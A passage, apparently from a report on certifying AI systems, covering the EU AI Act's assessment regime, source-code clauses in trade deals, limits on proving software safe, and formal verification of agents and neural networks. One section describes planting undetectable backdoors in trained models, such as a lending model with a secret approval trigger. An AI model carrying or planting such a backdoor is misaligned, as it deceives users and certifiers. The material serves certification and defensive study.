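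It is also unclear whether an authority that asks for source code can insist on the weights, because the Act does not define "source code". The authority could use other powers, including a general right under EU product law to examine software embedded in a product when it needs to do so to check compliance.

The amendments of 2026 gave the same powers to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Separate rules apply to the models themselves. The office can order a company to provide access to its systems and explain them, inspect its premises, copy its records and question its staff. If a company refuses to submit to an investigation, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily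 income or turnover. When one of these systems needs outside assessment before sale, the office is responsible for the assessment and must delegate the work to a notified body.

These are stronger tools than any certifier has, but an authority normally uses them after a system has reached the public, and only on the few systems that attract its attention.

### The position in late 2026

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. An EU amending regulation, signed on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The stated reasons were delays in standards and national preparations. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of makers, called the changes "more cosmetic than real"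 and concluded that the EU had mainly given itself more time.

The later dates also let more models qualify for an exemption. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the duties begin, it can go on selling that model without an assessment as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, but a private stadium could go on installing an uncertified system of an old design for many years.

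The standards are further behind than the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, but it concerns quality management, so it sets no threshold for what a system should do. The rest are still in development.

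That leaves certifiers with access to evidence but without specific criteria to check it against. The Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy to be at an "appropriate" level. For the stadium, somebody has to decide whether 500 night-time faces are sufficient and whether one false match per thousand fans is appropriate. Until a standard gives at least a method for deciding, two notified bodies could read the same file, run the same tests and reach opposite but defensible conclusions.

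A lack of harmonised standards also means that more systems must go to notified bodies, because makers of biometric systems lose the option of internal control. Similarly, some makers of toys and other products may skip outside assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all of the Act's technical requirements.

It is unclear how many notified bodies have been designated under the Act, but there are probably very few. *Article 35* requires the European Commission to publish a list of them with the activities each one covers. A member state needs a designating authority before it can designate any. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks national preparations, found in June 2026 that nine of the 27 member states had designated both that authority and a market surveillance authority. The situation was partly clear in twelve, and the other six had designated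 neither.

The testing company DEKRA was the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems, according to BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*. However, designation is a separate decision by a member state. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. The association had already told the Commission in 2025 that a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act (Taylor, *Euro Roundup*, 2025).

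The amendments temporarily allow notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices and lifts to assess the AI in them too, if their existing designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The regulation's preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months, which would end about six months before the product duties start. The article itself sets only the application deadline, so a body that has applied but is still waiting for a decision may not know whether it can keep assessing AI.

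### Trade secrets and trade agreements

Makers have good reasons to resist handing over code and models. Anyone who obtains a copy can use it at almost no cost, and a leak can't be undone. A notified body that specialises in face recognition will examine rival companies' products, and its engineers may later work for one of them. Source code can also help an attacker find weaknesses. Governments have used security reviews to extract technology. In 2014 China's banking regulator drew up rules that would have required suppliers of banking technology to hand over source code, but it suspended them in 2015 after protests from foreign governments and companies.

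Trade negotiators have responded with clauses that forbid a government to demand source code from foreign companies as a condition of selling their software. The clauses differ most in what they leave to regulators:

| Agreement | What it protects | Main room for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP), in force 2018 | Source code of mass-market software | Software for critical infrastructure is outside the clause |
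| United States, Mexico and Canada, in force 2020 | Source code and the algorithms expressed in it | Regulators and courts may require it for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or proceeding |
| EU and United Kingdom, provisionally applied from 2021 | Source code | Courts and competition authorities may require it; certification procedures must rely on the general exceptions |
| EU and New Zealand, in force 2024 | Source code | Regulators and conformity assessment bodies may see it, before or after sale, to check compliance |

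Article 74(13) would fit well within most of these exceptions, since an authority asks for the code of one system, for stated reasons. Routine certification fits less well, because a rule that every face-recognition system must undergo a code review before sale makes access a condition of sale, which the clauses forbid. Under the agreement with the United Kingdom, the EU would have to defend such a rule through the general exceptions, for example by showing that it was necessary to protect health or safety. A British supplier could reply that testing would give the same protection with less intrusion. The New Zealand agreement avoids that argument by naming conformity assessment bodies, and it mentions compliance with rules against discrimination and bias.

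Source-code clauses have lost some political support. In October 2023 the United States, previously their leading advocate, stopped backing one in the World Trade Organization's electronic-commerce talks, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies at home. Business groups objected that this exposed American companies to the kind of demand China had made. The text that came out of the talks in 2024 contains no source-code clause.

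The main argument on the regulators' side is that inspecting code in confidence does not publish it. The AI Act binds notified bodies and authorities to confidentiality and explicitly protects source code, and a trade secret that an inspector learns under such a duty remains a trade secret in law. Aircraft makers have shown their code to reviewers for decades and still compete. An exception limited to specific investigations may also come too late, because an authority usually needs some sign of trouble before it opens one, and a fault that appears only in rare conditions may give no sign until it has hurt someone.

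The AI Act leaves part of this dispute to the courts. Point 4.5 expressly preserves trade-secret law, so a maker might argue that this law entitles it to refuse a notified body access to its model. The argument is probably weak, because the EU's trade secrets directive treats acquiring a secret as lawful where EU law requires or allows it, and point 4.5 is EU law. But the directive's clearest protection for compulsory disclosure concerns public authorities, and a notified body is usually a private company.

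Much of the conflict is about giving certifiers copies of a system rather than letting them examine it. The case for secrecy is strong against a rule that would put a maker's complete code and weights on a certifier's own computers, but much weaker against an inspection on the maker's premises or through a remote connection that lets the certifier run and examine a model without being able to download it. The Act already provides for remote access to data sets, and point 4.5 does not prevent the same arrangement for models.

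## What code and test records cannot prove in principle

Even if a maker let a certifier read all of its source code, examine its trained models and go through every test record, mathematics would still limit what the certifier could prove. No automatic method of analysis works on every program, and testing cannot show that a very rare failure is rare enough. A dishonest maker may also be able to hide a fault where no practical inspection will find it. However, people often overstate these limits.

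### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem. Running the program does not solve it, because a program that is still running after a year might finish later.

The proof assumes that a checker exists that always correctly determines whether a program will finish on a given input. A programmer could then build a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if the answer is yes and stops at once if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong either way, so a checker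 that is always right cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1951 to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on a program's behaviour and not on how its code is written. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

No tool can decide, for every possible infusion pump program, whether the program keeps the pump from delivering more than 10 millilitres of a drug an hour into a patient's vein. If such a tool existed, an engineer could use it to find out whether any unrelated program ever finishes. The engineer would write a pump program that runs the unrelated program without letting it control the pump, and sets the pump to 50 millilitres an hour only after the unrelated program finishes. This pump program would break the limit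 if and only if the unrelated program finishes, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

So no certifier can have a tool that correctly determines, for every program and every safety requirement, whether the program meets the requirement. In *Accountable Algorithms*, an article about automated decisions, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) conclude that observers can never be certain that a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. Designing systems this way is sound advice, but the conclusion is a little stronger than the theorem supports, since a program may be simple enough to analyse even if nobody planned it that way.

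Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. A pump program whose only instruction sets the rate to 5 millilitres obviously respects the limit, and engineers have proved properties of much longer programs.

The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real pump has finite memory, so in principle somebody could check every state it can be in, but the number of possible states for a single kilobyte of memory has more than 2,400 digits. A neural network that performs a fixed number of steps always finishes, so the obstacle is the computation needed to cover all its possible inputs, not undecidability. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the general case that Rice's theorem addresses.

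A certifier doesn't have to judge every program. It can certify only programs written in a restricted style that tools can analyse, or programs that come with a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, even if finding it took years. Under this policy, the certifier will reject some safe programs, and their makers will have to rewrite them.

The legal scholar Deven Desai, in *Algorithms and The Law*, accepts that no general tool can make software transparent, but denies that this frees software makers from responsibility. Desai and Kroll developed the argument for lawyers in *Trust But Verify* (2017), which warns against laws that assume anyone can disclose code and then test it for whatever property the law requires.

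### Analysis that misses nothing of one kind

Static analysis examines code without running it. Engineers call an automatic analyser "sound" for a certain kind of fault if it never misses a fault of that kind. Rice's theorem implies that a sound analyser that always finishes must sometimes flag code that has no such fault.

Many sound analysers work with ranges instead of exact values. Suppose the pump's software stores a sensor reading between 0 and 10, keeps a backup copy, and later divides by "reading minus backup plus 1". The two are always equal, so the divisor is always 1. But an analyser that tracks only each number's range calculates that the divisor could be anything from −9 to 11. That range includes zero, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero, which might crash the pump. An engineer must then show that the alarm is false or rewrite the line. But if the analyser raises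 no such alarm anywhere in the program, no input can make the program divide by zero.

This works on large programs. In 2003 the French analyser Astrée examined the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, and established that it was free of several kinds of fault that can crash a program. Testing could not have supported that conclusion, because the conclusion covers every possible input and tests can cover only some of them.

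Many commercial tools for checking code are not sound, meaning they can miss errors, because they only search for patterns that often indicate mistakes. In 2014 engineers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read private data from servers. Kroll and colleagues point out that the mistake was a common one, had passed a review by other programmers, and went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Even the best commercial tools for finding this class of error missed it because its structure was slightly unfamiliar. Some programming languages make the mistake impossible to write, so a certifier could rule it out by asking which language the maker used.

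A sound result covers only the kind of fault the analyser checks for. Software that never crashes can still run a pump at the wrong rate, and the analyser would have raised no alarm about the spoiler rule that failed at Warsaw. It can detect a wrong pump rate only if it has a precise specification of the correct rate.

### What the source code leaves out

Kroll and colleagues raise further objections to relying on source code, most of which do not depend on Rice's theorem. A program's behaviour can depend on its surroundings, including the time of day and the other software on the machine. Most programs also use code from shared libraries, and the same line can behave very differently with another version of a library. A learning system's code also omits what the system learned. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that even a list of a model's variables and their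 weights is not enough without key information about the training data.

Logs, the files in which a program records its own actions, cannot by themselves prove what a system did, because they are ordinary files that an operator or intruder can rewrite to describe events that never happened. A certifier who relies on logs needs to know who was able to alter them.

Publishing code proves even less when the program makes random choices. The United States, for example, holds an annual lottery for a limited number of immigration visas. Even if the government published the lottery's entire source code and the list of applicants, a corrupt official could run the program thousands of times, keep a draw in which a friend won, and discard the rest. That draw would be consistent with the published code, and nobody could tell from the code that the other draws had taken place.

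Kroll and colleagues propose instead that the operator commit to a rule in advance by publishing a short string of characters computed from it. The string conceals the rule but makes it impractical to substitute another one later. Any random numbers the rule uses must come from a source that no interested party controls, such as a public roll of dice after the commitment. The operator can then use cryptographic methods to prove to an overseer that each result followed from the committed rule, without revealing the rule. Such a proof verifies that the operator applied one rule consistently, but as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, it can't establish that the rule was a good one.

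Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that discrimination often originates in society rather than in the code, so technical constraints on the decision process cannot rule out bias. A hiring program could faithfully apply a rule fixed in advance to every applicant and still disadvantage women because the rule rewards something that employers have long denied them. Detecting this kind of bias requires examining the outcomes as well.

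Some objections to disclosure are that it would help people game the system. Tax cheats, for example, could exploit a published list of the signs that trigger an audit. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that decision-makers can use worries about gaming and trade secrets to hide self-serving behaviour. Confidential inspection avoids most of the gaming problem, as it does for trade secrets.

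### How many tests are enough

Test records have a different limit, which is statistical. Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli explain that software's faults are present from the start, but the outside world supplies inputs in an unpredictable order. Failures therefore occur as if by chance, whenever an input reaches a fault.

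Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, a certifier can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. This means that if the true rate were higher, the system would complete 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

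*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred on the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

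The 275 million miles would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Stronger claims need much more driving, while claims about more frequent events need far less:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
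| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock add that the human benchmark changes over time. In 1994 there were 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and cars have since become safer, so a company could spend years proving that its cars were safer than an outdated benchmark.

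In December 2025, the safety researcher Phil Koopman described the study as dated because others had since explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), replying on the same mailing list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, saw nothing dated in the study's questions, calculations or answers. Ladkin seems right about the arithmetic. The fleet can grow, however, and ten thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about seven weeks. But a company normally puts that many cars on the road only after somebody has decided that they are safe enough, which is the decision the certifier has to make.

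Ladkin also noted that Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion for aircraft decades earlier. Aviation engineers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. At that rate, one copy of the software would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would still take 114 years. DO-178C therefore sets no failure rate for software and relies on evidence about how engineers wrote and checked it.

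Testers usually repair faults as they find them. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project the resulting improvement forward. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its testers had removed one fault, and on fewer than one in a thousand after they had removed six. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the target once the testers had removed 23 faults, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

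Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine the outputs by vote. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, they would very rarely fail together. But programmers may find the same parts of a problem hard and make the same mistakes there. Butler and Finelli found that experiments with such programs gave no support for assuming independence, and that checking the assumption at these failure rates would take as much testing as the assumption was meant to save.

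These figures are for systems that must respond many times a second. A system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, could reach Butler and Finelli's target after about 16 months of testing. Butler and Finelli caution that slow systems usually take longer to test on each input, and that someone must also check whether each answer is correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also finds that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so makers who only follow the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically for critical systems in general are relatively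 modest.

### When a clean record counts

The 3/*n* rule depends on assumptions, such as independence between test runs, that a certifier has to check in the test record. If the maker runs the same simulated junction a thousand times with trivial changes, the car will probably pass every time or fail every time, so the thousand runs provide little more evidence than one.

Test conditions must also match the conditions of use. A hundred million miles on dry suburban streets provide very little evidence of how a car will perform in snow. A test programme that gives snow a tenth of its real share of driving will understate the overall failure rate of a car that fails more often in snow.

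The software must also stay the same. Strictly speaking, every update resets the mileage count to zero, because the miles already driven are evidence about the old version. Makers may often be right when they argue that an update was too small to matter, but the certifier would have to check this by looking at what changed in the code, because the mileage cannot show it.

In a Bayesian approach, an assessor starts with some confidence in a system based on how its engineers designed it, then uses tests to strengthen that confidence. This can considerably reduce the number of miles required, but the result is only as reliable as the initial confidence. Ladkin expects such calculations to lead to similar conclusions.

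Access to the code can reduce the testing burden more directly. Kroll and colleagues explain that if static analysis shows a program treats a class of inputs identically, one test can cover the whole class. Suppose a heating controller has a single rule, to switch on below 18 degrees. A tester who can see only inputs and outputs might try hundreds of temperatures and still be unsure about the rest. A reviewer who has read the rule needs perhaps three tests, one below 18, one above it and one at exactly 18. This is one of the best reasons to disclose code to a certifier, but it applies less to trained networks, because people can seldom tell from the weights which inputs a network treats alike.

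### Faults that somebody has hidden

Testing is poor protection against a dishonest maker, because the statistics assume that test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. An attacker who has planted a back door, a hidden response to a secret input, will choose that input deliberately, and random testing has almost no chance of finding it.

Reading the code is better protection, but skilled programmers can defeat it. Kroll and colleagues cite an annual contest in which entrants write programs that secretly misbehave, for example by miscounting votes, but look harmless to other programmers. They also cite a back door in Juniper's network security devices that went undetected for years despite expert review.

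In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, pointed out that a tampered compiler can add behaviour that appears nowhere in the source code it translates. A reviewer could therefore read every line of a clean program and still approve something harmful. Reading the compiler's source may not help either, because another compiler translated that source and may also have been tampered with.

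Thompson's argument has good practical replies. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed that engineers can check a compiler by translating its source with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. Reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, allow similar comparisons for ordinary programs. The certifier still has to trust something, but can spread that trust over several suppliers who are unlikely to be conspiring.

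Trained models are harder to certify this way. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can tamper with a model so that no efficient inspection will reveal it. A company that trains a lending model for a bank could keep a secret way to get any application approved by altering it slightly. If the bank's examiner can only supply inputs and observe outputs, this result applies to any such model. For certain training methods, it holds even if the examiner has the weights and the training data. Full access to a model trained by one of these methods would therefore not help a European notified body detect the tampering.

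The result assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a practical amount of time. Nobody has proved this, but much of the encryption in daily use depends on similar assumptions, so it would be strange for a certifier to rely on their being false.

The result shows only that some tampering is undetectable, and the version that holds even when an examiner has full access does not cover every kind of network. The result also concerns deliberate sabotage. If a model performs badly at night because its training data contained no night-time images, no cryptography hides the weakness, and an examiner may well find it.

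A certifier can also try to disable a back door without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that this is possible for some learning tasks. Alternatively, the certifier can supervise the training, or repeat it with the disclosed data and its own random numbers, and certify the resulting model. This prevents the trainer from tampering with the finished weights, but somebody could still have corrupted the data beforehand. Repeating the training is affordable for a small network that reads runway signs. Few certifiers could pay for the computing to retrain the largest models, so most would have to observe the maker's training run or trust the maker's account of it.

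## Proving properties of autonomous systems mathematically

A maker can spare the certifier some of these difficulties by supplying a formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property under stated assumptions. The proof covers every input the model allows, including those known only to an attacker. For example, if a lending model is proved to reject every applicant with no income, no back door in its weights can get such an applicant approved.

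A certifier can check a proof mechanically, without having to trust whoever wrote it. The certifier still has to read the property it proves, the model and the assumptions, and judge whether they fit the product.

### Checking a program's choices

Proofs about an autonomous system are easier if its engineers separate its decision-making from its steering. The computer scientists Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues base their approach on this separation. A component called a rational agent makes the high-level choices, such as whether to turn back, and conventional control software carries them out. The agent's program consists of beliefs and goals, which are entries in a database, and plans, which are rules for acting on them. A belief might be "altitude 1,000 feet", and a plan might be to start an avoidance manoeuvre if an intruder alert arrives during cruise.

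An aircraft can follow infinitely many paths, but the agent only receives messages such as "intruder ahead" and chooses from a short list of actions. A computer can therefore check every combination, which is called model checking. Fisher and Dennis's group uses a checker that runs the agent's actual program and, wherever two things could happen next, follows both. If a run violates the property, the checker prints it step by step. The number of runs grows quickly. For example, ten yes-or-no messages at each of three moments allow over a billion combinations.

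Certifiers can also ask why such a system made a choice. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a car that speeds because its recorded speed limit is wrong with one that speeds because speeding seems the best way to avoid an accident.

These proofs cover a system's choices but not the effects of those choices. For a robot searching a collapsed building, a checker can prove that the robot leaves an area only after recording that it found a survivor or that the area is empty. The checker can't prove that the area is actually empty, since a survivor may be under rubble where the sensors don't reach. Any claim about whether survivors are present therefore needs separate evidence about the sensors.

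### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues applied this method to an agent that flies a simulated unmanned aircraft. The agent takes the aircraft through eleven phases, from waiting on the ramp to taxiing in at the destination. It repeatedly polls seven subsystems, including the fuel gauge, the route planner and a sensor that detects other aircraft. The researchers wrote 23 properties, some based on the British Rules of the Air and others on airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot even where no rule requires it.

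Each property is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for what is always or eventually true. The formula for avoiding collisions is:

□ (B intruder → ◇ B emergency-avoid)

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and B means "the agent believes". So whenever the agent has recorded an intruder on a collision course, it will eventually record that it has entered its emergency avoidance phase.

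| Requirement | What the checker proved | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft meeting head-on must each turn right | After recording an intruder, the agent eventually enters the avoidance phase | The sensor detects every intruder, and the planner steers right |
| No taxiing without permission | The agent never records that it is taxiing without having recorded a clearance | The planner produces only permitted routes, and the controls follow them |
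| Check the fuel before taxiing | The agent orders taxiing only when it holds a fuel reading | The gauge does not report an old value |

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. The rule for head-on encounters requires a right turn, but the formula doesn't mention direction, because the planner chooses it and the proof assumes the planner chooses correctly. Two other collision rules became the same formula, because the agent can respond to any of them only by changing phase. The formula's "eventually" also sets no deadline, so an agent that changed phase after the collision would satisfy it.

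Another rule requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. The messages between components contain no distances, so Webster and colleagues added a simple physical model of two aircraft flying towards each other at the same altitude. They checked sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the property held throughout. At the longest range, the closest approach in the model was 1,129 feet, but a detailed flight simulator gave 820 feet for the same encounter. The results differed partly because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly. With a realistic turn rate, the model gave 929 feet, and the property still held. The simulator's 820 feet also satisfies the rule, but if the rule had required 900 feet, the improved model would have passed an encounter that failed in the simulator.

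The proof also became narrower when the model included physical distances. It covered only a single aircraft approaching head-on, whereas the version with a simple alert covered an intruder from any direction.

The exercise found a real fault. One property required the agent to delete each fuel reading eventually, so that it never held two at once. The checker found a violation in under six minutes. The agent received readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two, so it might have approved a route based on an old reading. The fault had not shown up in simulated flights because the aircraft always had enough fuel. After the researchers added the missing deletion, the checker explored every branch in about two hours and found no violation.

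### Writing down what pilots already know

Fisher and colleagues propose a certification framework with three layers. The reactions layer is the autopilot, which responds to the surroundings through feedback. The rules layer follows explicit rules such as the Rules of the Air. The principles layer handles situations that no rule covers or where breaking a rule is safest, as when a car crosses to the wrong side of the road to get round an obstacle. Model checking suits the rules layer best, and researchers have also used it on principles written into an agent's program. Reactions involve continuous movement, so engineers must either use more specialised mathematics or simplify heavily.

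Under the framework, regulators must state requirements far more precisely than they do for people. A human pilot would notice if a wing came off, so no regulation requires a check, but developers have to build that check into software. An air traffic control program could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft, so the requirements must also state how much traffic it has to handle. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the way authorities license people. The regulator would decide how to assess software for each skill that a pilot's licence tests or assumes. A written exam would be unsuitable because a program could memorise the material without being able to apply it.

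Formalising regulations is slow work. The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and some of the rules can be read in several ways. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) judged that formalising all of them would not be practically feasible. Language models have probably made the drafting easier since then, but someone still has to decide which reading the regulator meant.

### Proofs about neural networks

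A neural network has no plans for a certifier to read, but it is a mathematical function, so people can prove statements about its outputs. Many networks are built from a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1, two neurons and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(2*x* − 1)

*h*₂ = ReLU(0.5 − *x*)

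*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.2. A verifier can calculate the range of each value in the network from the range of *x*, as some static analysers do for program variables. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then 2*x* − 1 is between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ is between 0 and 1. Likewise, 0.5 − *x* is between −0.5 and 0.5, so *h*₂ is between 0 and 0.5. Adding the upper limits gives *y* ≤ 1.5, which neither proves nor refutes the requirement, because *h*₁ reaches its maximum only at *x* = 1 and *h*₂ only at *x* = 0.

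The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range at *x* = 0.5. Below that point, *h*₁ is always 0, so *y* is at most 0.5. Above it, *h*₂ is always 0, so *y* is at most 1. Therefore *y* never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

One split was enough here, but in the worst case a verifier must consider both states of every neuron. For 300 neurons, that makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This is a milder obstacle than Rice's theorem, because a method that always gives the right answer exists. But no known method is fast on every network, and one would exist only if P = NP, which is an open question.

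The proof translates logic puzzles into neural networks. In the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*", each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the number of satisfied parts is *n* = *a* + *b* + (1 − *c*). A neuron computing ReLU(1 − *n*) therefore gives 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network must also reject values between 0 and 1, so for each variable *x* it includes the term ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Adding up all these terms gives a network that can output 0 only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and computer scientists have tried for decades to find a method that does this, without success.

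Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing an encounter, including the distance to the intruder and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. They tested ten properties, including that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved many of the properties and found a counterexample to at least one, but some runs took days and others never finished.

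Verifiers have improved a great deal since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest in which each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. On the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It found proofs for 1,982 and violations for 1,182. Its results on six groups of problems give an idea of the range:

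| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable scores throughout a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every modelled state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Text filters for chatbots | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
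| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same label if the camera moves slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | Same label if the pixels change slightly | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label if the pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network is over 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. The breadth of the property matters more. The proofs covering every modelled state are for tiny networks that control systems with two to six variables. The proofs about object recognition cover camera movements of distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Almost a third of the main track's problems also come from the small text filters, so the 94% would be a poor guide to how well a verifier would work on a driverless car.

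For image networks, the property to be proved is hard even to specify. Nobody can write a formula for "contains a child in a wheelchair", so the property is usually that the network gives the same label to an image and to slightly altered copies of it. Proving this is useful against someone tampering with the pixels, but a certifier can't conclude anything from it about how the network will label a photograph of another child in another street.

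Makers can train networks to be easier to verify, but doing so lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained this way. When the proof only had to cover brightness changes of up to 2/255 of the full scale, one network labelled 84% of test images correctly, and 66% were provably safe from such changes. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labelled about 57% correctly, and about 35% were provably safe.

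Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools for at least one wrong result or missing counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 properties of a set of vision networks, while the overall winner proved 123. Nobody found a violation, so ACT may have been right, but the organisers had no way to confirm it. They hope eventually to require a proof that another program can check, and a certifier should ask for one now. Many tools also treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a property proved by a very narrow margin may not hold on the installed hardware.

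Language models are even harder to verify because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. The paper argues that proofs are practical only for inputs restricted to a set with a known structure, such as text that follows a fixed grammar. That restriction might suit a model that reads standard forms, but not a public chatbot, which has to accept anything people type.

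### Proving a small monitor instead

Engineers can avoid proving anything about a large network by putting a small, verified program between it and the machine. Fisher and colleagues discuss runtime verification, in which a monitor checks a running system against a formal requirement. The monitor works with the real inputs, which are not available to a proof completed beforehand. For requirements that must never be broken, the monitor has to check each action before the machine carries it out, because detecting a violation afterwards is too late.

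Daniel Jackson and colleagues developed such a design for cars in *Certified Control* (2021). Checking that the road is clear normally requires perception software, which may be as hard to verify as the rest of the car, so they leave perception to the main controller, which can use neural networks. With each proposed action, the controller submits a certificate, which is evidence that the action is safe. For driving straight ahead, the certificate might contain laser measurements spaced too closely across the lane for an obstacle to fit between them. The monitor only checks the evidence, which is much easier than finding it, so the monitor can be small enough to verify formally.

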